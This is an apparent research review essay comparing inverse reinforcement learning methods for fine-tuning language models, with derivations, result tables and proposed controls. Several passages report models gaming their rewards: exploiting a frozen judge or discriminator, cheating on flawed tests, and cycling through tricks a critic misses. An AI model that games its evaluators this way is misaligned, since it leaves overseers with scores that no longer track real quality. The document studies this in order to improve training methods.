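If the learned reward is what improves a model, some of the improvement should remain when the model never trains on its own text. Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in a September 2024 paper by fine-tuning language models with a form of inverse soft-Q learning that uses only demonstrations. Compared with SFT, this improved task scores modestly and the diversity of answers more. Their models are long out of date, but later inverse RL work on text has mostly gone back to sampling from the model, so this paper remains the main test of a learned reward without the model's own samples.

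### How the need for own samples disappears

The derivation starts from an objective much like Ho and Ermon's. Count how often a model reaches each prefix s and then writes token a, using a discount factor γ to give later tokens less weight. Call the resulting distribution μ, and the demonstrator's μ_E. Training should minimise

D(μ, μ_E) − λH

where D is a divergence, H is the entropy of the model's choices, and λ controls how strongly the method favours variety.

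Calculating D directly would require the demonstrator's probabilities, which are unknown. A standard identity replaces it with a search for a reward function r. For the chi-squared divergence, the reward should minimise

[average of r²/4 − r over the demonstrations] + [highest average of r − λ log π that any policy π can reach on its own text]

The first bracket favours rewards that are positive on the demonstrations but not very large. The second penalises rewards that other behaviour could also collect. (The paper prints the squared part with a minus sign, but its final loss requires a plus.)

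The second bracket still seems to need text from the model. Soft Q-learning removes that need, because for any reward the best policy and its values satisfy

r(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) = V(s) − γV(s′)

where V(s) is the expected future reward from prefix s, including the entropy bonus, and s′ is s with a added. Over a whole answer, the right-hand side adds up to the value of the prompt, because the other terms cancel. For example, if the values along an answer are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and γ is 1, the differences add up to 3. Any other answer to that prompt also gives 3. Averaging over the demonstrated answers therefore gives the same result as averaging over the model's own, so the method can use demonstrations for both brackets.

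The same equation also lets us write r in terms of π and V. After substituting this, rescaling V by λ and absorbing a constant factor, Wulfmeier and colleagues get a loss for each demonstrated token:

−log π(a | s) + λ [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

The first part is the SFT loss, so λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT. The second part is a squared temporal-difference term, which compares value estimates at successive steps. The method needs no separate value network, since V(s) comes directly from the model's logits. It also needs no reinforcement learning stage, because any set of logits defines a reward for which the model is already the best policy.

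### What the temporal-difference term does

SFT leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined, but the new term depends on it. With γ = 1, the term is zero when adding a token to the prefix changes the value by that token's log-probability.

Suppose a demonstrated token has probability 0.5, so its log-probability is −0.69, and the value before it is 2. The term is zero if the value after it is 1.31. If that value is 4 instead, the bracket is −2.69 and its square is about 7.2. With λ = 0.1, this adds 0.72 to the loss, about as much as the SFT part. Training can reduce the term by changing the logits at either prefix, so later tokens in the answer can affect how the model learns earlier ones. All the prefixes still come from demonstrations.

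Apart from its scale, the expression in brackets is the reward that the logits imply, which Li, Vu and colleagues later derived from SFT models. The term therefore penalises large positive or negative rewards on demonstrated tokens, so it looks a lot like a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

A small example shows how the new loss can increase diversity. Suppose the last token of an answer is A in 80% of demonstrations and B in 20%, and the value after the last token is zero. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches these frequencies. With λ = 0.5, the new loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 0.68 and B about 0.32. The model is more varied than the demonstrator because the original objective included an entropy bonus.

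But most fine-tuning datasets have only one answer per prompt, and for these the best solution need not be any more varied. A model could memorise every answer by giving each demonstrated token a logit of 0 and all other tokens very low logits, which would bring both parts of the loss close to zero. The term therefore doesn't rule out memorisation. If it prevents overfitting in practice, it probably does so by changing what the network learns during training.

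### Results on four tasks

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and XSUM, a dataset for summarizing news articles in one sentence. They also trained a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) and WMT22, an English-to-German translation dataset with 285 million examples. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, a measure of how much a model's answers overlap with one another, so lower scores mean more diversity.

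For the T5 models, the offline method gave small gains in task scores, most clearly in mathematics, and a larger gain in diversity. As a control, the researchers added an entropy bonus to SFT at each token. Accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as they increased the bonus, and a weight of 0.1 ruined the larger model's summaries on XSUM. Making SFT's predictions more random therefore didn't reproduce the result.

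With PaLM 2, the offline method scored higher than SFT on all three tasks at low sampling temperatures, which favour the most likely tokens. But SFT gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in part of the lower-accuracy range. This comparison used only one value of λ per task.

GAIL was much harder to get working. The T5 models had to start from an SFT checkpoint, and the PaLM 2 runs were very difficult to stabilise. A model can end its answer at any point, so negative rewards from the discriminator can teach it to stop at once. With positive rewards, the summarisation model often wrote up to the maximum length instead. Adding the SFT loss helped with this.

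The offline method was also faster than training on the model's own samples would have been. One update of the smallest T5 model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT, and generating a batch of samples from the model would have added 443. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT, and sampling would have added 1,823.

The offline method seems to protect against overfitting on small datasets. On small subsets of XSUM, SFT's performance peaked and then fell as training continued, while the offline method's did not. An entropy bonus did not prevent the fall. On GSM8K, the offline method outperformed SFT at every dataset size.

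Wulfmeier and colleagues report larger gains on smaller datasets and on datasets with longer answers, and relate this to compounding errors. The evidence for this link is weak, because overfitting also gets worse with less data, and datasets with longer answers differ in many other ways, such as whether the task is mathematics or summarisation.

### Adding own samples back

To measure what the model's own samples contribute, the researchers added some to the data for the temporal-difference term, while still computing the SFT term on demonstrations only. For the smallest T5 model on GSM8K, this barely changed accuracy but made the answers considerably more diverse.

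The appendix gives figures for translation with PaLM 2. The table shows BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, on the test set.

| λ | No own samples | 10% own samples | 20% own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 32.34 | 32.77 | 32.31 |
| 0.05 | 34.84 | 34.50 | 34.40 |
| 0.1 | 34.51 | 34.56 | 34.54 |
| 0.9 | 34.35 | 34.41 | 33.99 |

The temporal-difference term adds about 2 points in every column, while the model's own samples add essentially nothing. When λ is 0, these samples have no effect on the loss, so the three runs in the first row are all SFT. They differ by up to 0.46 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gain from the term is well above that, but most of the differences between columns are not. Once λ is above zero, its size hardly matters.

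Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the small effect on task scores to the model's inability to undo a mistake in text that only grows. Cundy and Ermon made a similar argument for a backspace token. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example in which an agent has to move along a row of states to a goal. In each state it can continue along the row or move up out of it, and 10% of the time it does the opposite of what it chose. The demonstrations contain no mistakes.

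In one version, an agent that has left the row can return by choosing the right action. Training with the agent's own samples raised the success rate in this version by more than 11% compared with offline training. In the other version, the agent can't return, and the difference was much smaller and within the uncertainty of the results.

The toy problem is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show that text resembles the version with no way to recover from a mistake, since a model can often correct one later in the text. The explanation also covers only task scores, not why including the model's own samples made answers more diverse. A possible reason is that when training includes these samples, the loss's penalty on large positive or negative rewards also applies to tokens that the model wrote but no demonstrator did. The penalty should therefore discourage very negative rewards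 on those tokens, which may preserve some of their probability.

This is also a mild form of on-policy training. The model's own samples enter only through the temporal-difference term, so no teacher or judge grades its continuations. Fuller on-policy methods could well gain more. When Fanconi and colleagues scored only the end of each solution, their method beat SFT on GSM8K by about 14 to 16 points for three models, though with help from its correctness check. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, its results ranged from 3.9 points below SFT to 1.7 above.

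### Whether the learned reward tracks quality

Wulfmeier and colleagues also added up the implied reward of every token in an answer and calculated the rank correlation between this total and the answer's task score. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count the single words and word pairs that a summary shares with a reference.

| Task | Task score | Inverse RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
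| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These figures come from the version in which 10% of the samples were the model's own. The researchers found that these samples were important for consistent correlations on all the tasks. This is plausible because demonstrations contain few bad answers for a reward to learn from. The quality of the reward therefore depended partly on on-policy data, even though the gains in task scores did not.

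On WMT22 with 10% own samples, the correlation between reward and BLEU rose as λ increased, but the table of translation scores shows no matching improvement. This also counts against reward recovery as the explanation for the gain in BLEU.

The correlations may also overstate how useful the reward is. Without discounting, an answer's total reward is its log-probability plus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it can't help a developer choose between them. But the researchers calculated the correlations over whole validation sets, where the prompt's value could raise the correlation by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones.

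This comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage because SFT never trains the overall level of the logits. If the SFT column uses the same reward formula with λ = 0, as its label implies, the value of the prompt is largely arbitrary and could hide a relationship between log-probability and quality. Ranking several answers to the same prompt would be fairer.

ROUGE and BLEU measure similarity to a reference, so their higher correlations with the reward show mainly that the reward tends to be higher for answers that resemble the demonstrations. GSM8K accuracy is the only measure of correctness here, and it has the weakest correlation. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy depends only on the final number, while the reward covers the whole solution. They did not train another model on the frozen reward, so its reusability is untested.

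### Regularisation as an alternative explanation

The model improved even though it trained only on demonstrated prefixes and not on its own samples, which is evidence against a purely on-policy explanation. The gains are weaker evidence for reward recovery, because regularisation could also produce them. Robotics researchers have found a case where regularisation apparently produced such gains.

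*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, the adversarial method that can train on demonstrations alone. Given a single demonstration and no further interaction, it beat behavioural cloning on simulated robots, even though both policies had the same regularisation. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, found this surprising because, in theory, no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case.

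Li, Xu and colleagues reran the comparison between behavioural cloning and ValueDICE and noticed that cloning often did well early in training and then got worse, a typical sign of overfitting. With a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, cloning matched ValueDICE and came close to the expert. ValueDICE did poorly without its own regulariser. The original comparison may also have disadvantaged cloning by having it learn how much to vary its actions, which they found could hurt it badly.

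They also tried ValueDICE with γ = 0, which removes the link between each state and the next. This version could still beat cloning trained without weight decay, so the advantage didn't depend on planning ahead. They argue that offline methods can't achieve the benefits claimed for distribution matching, because demonstrations don't show what to do in states the demonstrator never visited.

Setting γ = 0 would be an informative control for text as well. The bracket in Wulfmeier and colleagues' loss would become log π(a | s) + V(s), which is the logit of the demonstrated token. The extra term would then penalise large logits and ignore the rest of the answer. If the gains remained, they would not come from connecting a token to what follows it. A second control would be to tune SFT's weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and stopping point as carefully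 as λ. No one appears to have run either control on a language model.

SFT did overfit on WMT22, but checkpoints were chosen by early stopping, so the 2-point gain doesn't come just from training SFT for too long. Other forms of regularisation could still explain the gain.

Ordinary regularisers hardly affect diversity, so it needs a different control. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The entropy of its outputs was 0.42 with SFT, 0.41 with weight decay and 0.43 with noise added to the input embeddings. Their method, GEM, raised it to 0.76 without learning a separate reward model or sampling any text.

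GEM raises the probability of a demonstrated token mainly by lowering that of the alternatives the model currently favours, which protects unlikely but reasonable tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model trained with GEM solved 82.5% of problems within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for SFT, while the average success rate was almost the same (32.6%, against 32.7% for SFT). GEM also reduced forgetting. Average performance on six other tests fell by 0.3 points after fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 for SFT.

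Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM is equivalent to SFT on probabilities rescaled by a temperature. Li, Chen and colleagues describe it as a game between two distributions, which makes it sound close to adversarial inverse RL. With their setting, if a demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, the trained model writes them about 73% and 27% of the time. The temporal-difference term produces a similar flattening.

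Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. When a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote short stories, Self-BLEU, which is lower for more diverse text, fell from 22.5 with SFT to 16.8 with focal loss and 14.3 with GEM. Another model scored their quality at 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 out of 5, respectively. More diverse answers are poor evidence of a recovered reward, since a change to the loss on each token can produce them. Comparing these losses with offline inverse soft-Q learning would show whether its value estimates add any benefit.

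Later papers use parts of the approach. *Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats distillation as temporal-difference imitation learning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) comes closer to testing reward recovery. Its method, PARED, learns a reward adversarially and needs no preference labels for the task. The reward helped in best-of-N selection, which doesn't train the model on its own samples, and reinforcement learning with the reward improved models both before and after SFT.

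## Holding own-output training fixed and varying the learned reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues kept a learned reward and removed most or all of the model's own samples. The reverse experiment always trains the model on its own samples and changes only the reward. The gain should grow with the reward's quality if the reward matters, but a poor reward should work nearly as well as a good one if training on its own samples is enough to improve the model.

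Adversarial inverse RL suits this experiment because researchers can enlarge, weaken or freeze the judge without changing the rest of the training loop. TextGAIL applied GAIL to a small pretrained language model in 2021, before reasoning models, but it also trained the generator on the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues point out that its tests measured the quality and diversity of text, not whether the generator learned to give exact answers. Recent experiments use tasks with checkable answers, so researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one.

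### One generator, judges of several sizes

Bou and colleagues call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Its judge never sees the generator's reasoning, and the judge's score is the only reward. They tested the method on three tasks that have automatic checkers. With RAL, they used the checkers only to measure results. The first task is multiplying two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model edits a small Python file so that an expression combines given numbers into a target. The third is converting SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a molecular formula.

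For each task, they kept the generator and the training settings the same and changed the size of the judge.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge as large as the generator | 0.861 (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.718 (1.7 billion) | 0.773 (8 billion) |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |
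| Checker as the reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Checker multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |

The scores are fractions of correct answers, except on Countdown-Code, where an answer that has the right format but fails gets 0.2. Assuming every answer had the right format, SFT solved about 31% of the Countdown-Code puzzles and RAL with the largest judge solved about 85%.

Comparing judges of different sizes isolates the effect of reward quality, because the generator trains on its own samples in every run. The larger judge added 9 points on multiplication and 16 on Countdown-Code, both well outside the margin of error, and 4 on SMILES, which is within it. Training on the model's own samples is therefore not enough by itself. The result still fits the fuller on-policy explanation, in which the learned reward grades those samples, because a better grader should help there too.

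A larger judge also has more knowledge from pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the better signal came from the demonstrations. But the generator reached 0.861 on multiplication with a judge that started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, so a high score didn't require a judge with more pretraining knowledge than the generator.

RAL roughly matched the checker on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where their margins of error overlap. RAL also trained for longer, which gave it a slight advantage because Bou and colleagues reported each run's best score on the held-out questions.

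On SMILES, RAL with the largest judge beat the checker by 14 points. Bou and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal when every answer to a prompt is wrong, whereas a judge can still score some wrong answers higher than others. This is plausible, but part of RAL's lead may be chance. Another run, which multiplied the checker's reward by the judge's score, beat the checker alone by 10 points, even though the two rewards should be nearly equivalent on this task. Wrong answers still get zero, correct answers to a prompt all give the same formula and so should get about the same score from the judge, and GRPO removes differences of scale.

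### How much of the gap to SFT comes from reasoning

On multiplication, RAL scored 0.949 and SFT scored 0.005, but this gap is weak evidence for a learned reward. The demonstrations contain only final answers, so SFT trained the model to write a seven- or eight-digit product immediately after the question. Bou and colleagues also tested the SFT model with reasoning switched off, while RAL's generator could work through the multiplication first. On SMILES, where they think explicit reasoning may matter less, SFT did better than every form of reinforcement learning, including training on the true checker.

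Cai and colleagues provide clearer evidence with their method, RARO. Its critic compares a demonstrated answer with a generated one, then either picks one as the demonstration or declares a tie. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. SFT solved 40.7% of the puzzles at every token budget, because it doesn't reason. RARO solved 33.1% with a budget of 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 54.4% with 2,048. All these RARO runs used the model's own samples and a learned reward, but RARO clearly beat SFT only when the model had enough tokens to reason.

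Cai and colleagues ran a better baseline, RL-Logit, which keeps both the model's own samples and its reasoning. The model reasons, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the demonstrated answer. RL-Logit uses the demonstrations and the same reinforcement learning algorithm as RARO, but no trained judge. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems.

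| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| SFT on answers | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| RL-Logit | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| RARO | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| Checker as the reward | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

RL-Logit achieved 38% of RARO's improvement over the untrained model at the two larger model sizes and 69% at the smallest. The rest depended on having a critic. RL-Logit fell much further behind RARO on the number puzzles, where it solved 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for the untrained model. Cai and colleagues think the untrained model's probabilities were too uninformative to serve as a reward for these puzzles. In poetry writing, the 7-billion-parameter RARO model won 25.0% of comparisons with the original poems, as judged by GPT-5, against 3.9% for RL-Logit and 5.9% for SFT.

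This is among the best evidence that the learned reward matters, but training RARO's model to compare solutions might also directly make it better at solving problems. One network serves as both policy and critic, and on DeepMath the critic's task received eight-ninths of the weight in the loss. The smallest model's accuracy was 41.3% with a shared network and 39.4% with two separate ones, a difference smaller than the noise, so this effect is probably not large.

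Cai and colleagues also tried three rounds of DPO, which treated the demonstrated answer as better than one the model had written. Starting from the SFT model, DPO reached at most 40.4% on the number puzzles and did worse than SFT on DeepMath at every size. Using the model's own answers as negative examples without reasoning was not enough.

The comparison by Fanconi and colleagues is fairer, because SFT also had full reasoning traces. Their method, R-AIRL, beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when it scored only the end of each solution. The gains were large on GSM8K, but elsewhere they were at most 1.7 points, within the margins of error. GSM8K was also the only dataset with human-written demonstrations, so SFT may have replaced a capable model's own way of reasoning with a terser human one. Training on the model's own samples would avoid that damage whatever reward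 was learned.

### What the judge has to learn

Multiplication is an unusually easy case for reward recovery, because each prompt has one correct answer and the demonstrations always give it. Suppose the generator is right with probability p. The formula for the ideal judge then gives

D(correct answer) = 1/(1 + p), and D(wrong answer) = 0

The correct answer scores 0.91 if p is 0.1 and 0.51 if p is 0.95. The ideal judge is therefore a perfect checker until the generator stops making mistakes. But with p at 0.95 and equal numbers of demonstrations and generated answers, it would look weak as a classifier, labeling at most 52.5% of them correctly, because most generated answers are identical to demonstrations.

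The experiments are consistent with this. On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, but it still gave higher scores to answers with smaller errors, and this correlation was stronger for larger judges. Some of the correlation reflects the difference between right and wrong answers. An ideal judge would give every wrong answer zero, however close it was, so any preference for near misses comes from the judge's uncertainty. This preference could help the generator early in training by giving it partial credit.

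In two tasks, the judge's prompt also stated the aim. The multiplication prompt describes the demonstrations as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules of the puzzle. The judge therefore had to learn to check answers against a stated aim, not to infer the aim from examples. The SMILES prompt states the question but doesn't describe what distinguishes a demonstration.

A judge can easily learn something other than correctness when many answers are acceptable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 human-written fixes. Their method, VARL, multiplies the judge's score by the result of the program's tests. It raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones, whereas training on the tests alone produced wholesale rewrites.

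Damani and colleagues also trained with the judge's score alone. The model learned to make small edits, as it did with SFT, but its accuracy didn't improve. Training a model on its own samples with a learned judge is therefore not always enough. They explain that the demonstrations show edit size directly but correctness only implicitly. Their judge was the same size as the generator, and a larger one might have done better, as it did on Countdown-Code.

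The judge was more useful when the tests were flawed. In a number puzzle whose tests could be cheated, a model trained on the tests alone learned to cheat. VARL, which uses the judge's score, raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating. Both methods trained on the model's own samples, so the difference came from the judge's score. However, Bou and colleagues note that the model had already been trained on examples of cheating, which made cheating more likely.

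Fanconi and colleagues tested R-AIRL without its rule that a generated solution counts as good if its answer matches the demonstrated one, so the judge learned only to tell demonstrations from generated text. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 31% on GSM8K without the rule and 56% with it. The rule also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. The model trained on its own samples in both cases, so the 25-point difference came from the reward. But the rule is close to a correctness check, so this improvement isn't evidence that the judge inferred correctness from the demonstrations.

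RAL succeeded without such a rule, probably in part because its judge is given only a number, an expression or a formula, which has little style to detect. R-AIRL's judge is given the whole solution, which contains many clues to who wrote it.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each token from expert reasoning traces. It uses much the same reward update as Cai and colleagues, but weights each of the model's samples by exp(r)/π, where r is the sample's reward and π its probability under the model. If two samples have the same reward and one is half as likely, it gets twice the weight. The weighting corrects for the fact that the current model isn't yet optimal for the current reward. The algorithm also uses an outcome reward and applies these weights only to samples that receive zero from it, so its results can't show what a reward learned from demonstrations alone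 would do. Wu and colleagues set supervised imitation aside when they discuss competing methods, and concentrate on other ways to learn rewards for reasoning steps.

### Frozen and co-trained judges

A judge may stop working as a reward once its own training stops, which would suggest that it had not learned a reward that describes the task. For example, suppose the demonstrations cover three topics equally often and a frozen judge scores them 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The generator maximises its reward by writing only about the topic that scores 0.60. If the judge keeps training, its ideal score for that topic falls to 0.25, because the topic is now three times as common in the generator's text as in the demonstrations, and the ideal scores for the two missing topics rise to 1. Damani and colleagues prove that rewarding a generator with the probability from an ideal, up-to-date judge amounts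 to reducing a divergence between the generator and the demonstrator, but this guarantee does not extend to a frozen judge.

Bou and colleagues saw a collapse of this kind when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write scientific abstracts. The demonstrations were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't mention that. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that trained alongside the generator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as before training.

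The result shows that one frozen judge was easy to exploit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the two judges also differed in other ways. Haiku, the frozen judge, was a different model and had never trained on the demonstrations. It compared a generated abstract with a real one and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while the other judge read one abstract and gave a probability. Haiku's prompt also named the biomedical domain, which should have made its task easier.

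Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a closer comparison in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, GAD, trains a student on its own samples when only the teacher's text is available, not its token probabilities. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. For the frozen version, they trained the student with SFT for one epoch, then trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs and froze it. After about 300 steps of training against this discriminator, the student began to exploit it, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator that trained alongside the student stayed reliable for thousands of steps.

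Here the student started from the same model whose answers the discriminator had learned to recognise, so the frozen score should have been most likely to work. It still failed once optimisation moved the student away from that starting point. This is fairly strong evidence that such scores provide corrections that apply only near the starting model, rather than a reusable description of a good answer.

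Other results from adversarial training suggest the same. Half of the examples that train RARO's critic come from a store of earlier answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. They also acknowledge that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

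Bou and colleagues saw similar cycles in their most ambitious experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. A 235-billion-parameter judge repeatedly lost and regained its ability to recognise the generator's current abstracts, though it could still recognise old ones. The final generator's abstracts fooled a panel of language models in 35% of comparisons with real ones, against 4% for SFT. They fooled biomedical experts 55% of the time, up from 44% before training, where 50% is chance. These figures measure resemblance to funded proposals, which the judge rewarded, rather than the quality of the science.

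There is better evidence that learned rewards can help choose among finished answers. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama and Qwen3 models to pick the best of 16 solutions written by a different model, Qwen2.5 after SFT. This improved accuracy for all 18 combinations of reward and dataset, by up to 13 points, even when the reward had been learned on a different subject. Cai and colleagues used RARO's critic to compare 16 answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. These results are stronger evidence that the rewards track answer quality than that they are fully reusable, because selecting from 16 samples involves far less optimization against a reward than thousands of training steps do.

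R-AIRL's reward can also locate errors within a solution. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best version of the reward, the drop came within seven tokens of the error in 66% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, 13 to 30 percentage points better than chance. However, R-AIRL's judge was trained on solutions with similar errors inserted, so the test mostly shows that it learned to detect errors of that kind.

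None of these experiments took the final judge from a successful adversarial run, froze it, and used it as the reward to train a fresh model. That would be the most direct test of whether the run had recovered a reusable reward.

### Weak, constant and random rewards

Another way to vary the reward is to make it worse. Ye and colleagues' baseline was SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's answers to held-out prompts at an average of 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after GAD, but 49.0 after GAD if the discriminator had no training before the adversarial stage. The student still trained on its own samples, but with a poor reward it did no better than after SFT. For a 3-billion-parameter student, changing the discriminator's loss from pairwise comparison to ordinary classification cut GAD's advantage over SFT from 1.4 points to 0.4.

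Pairing the smaller student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues argue the two networks need to be evenly matched. RAL skips updates when its judge becomes too accurate, which may be why it could benefit from much larger judges.

GAD's advantage may come partly from longer answers. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens per answer after GAD and 320 after SFT. The instructions to GPT-4o listed level of detail among the qualities to reward. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons, but they too could have favored detail.

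A constant reward would be a cleaner control. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, GRPO's only remaining training signal is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Cai and colleagues produced something close to this by accident. When they stopped RARO's critic from reasoning before its verdict, it eventually declared a tie every time. The training settings explain this, because a tie earned the critic 0.55, while guessing between the two answers would earn 0.5 on average. A critic that can't tell the answers apart therefore does best by always declaring a tie.

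The policy trained in this way still reached 35.9% on DeepMath, compared with 29.6% before training and 41.3% with a working critic, so it kept more than half of the improvement despite losing a useful reward. This isn't a true constant-reward run, because the policy may have learned something before the critic collapsed and it shared its weights with the critic. But the result shows that comparing a trained model with the untrained one can greatly overstate the learned reward's contribution.

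In RAL, answers in the wrong format get zero, so even with a judge that gave every answer the same score, the generator would learn to use the right format and to finish its reasoning before it ran out of tokens. Bou and colleagues' baselines don't include such a judge, although it would take little compute to run.

Random rewards can have surprisingly large effects. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for the right answer format alone by 13.8. The random and format rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

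In the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the updates from random rewards average out to zero. But GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and the researchers found that this limit favours behaviour that is already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers that do this from 65% to over 90%.

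Neither main explanation of inverse RL accounts for a gain like this. The reward contained nothing about the task, and the model couldn't learn from it which of its continuations repaired a mistake. Training only increased how often the model used an ability it already had. Most of the adversarial experiments used Qwen models and GRPO, so some of their gains over untrained models could have the same cause. The 14-point advantage over SFT that Fanconi and colleagues reported on GSM8K with a Llama model is harder to explain this way.

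The effect also can't easily explain differences between rewards on the same model. Random rewards would have helped RAL's generator about equally whether the judge was small or large, so they don't explain the 16-point difference on Countdown-Code. They also don't explain why RL-Logit barely improved on the number puzzles while RARO solved more than half of them.
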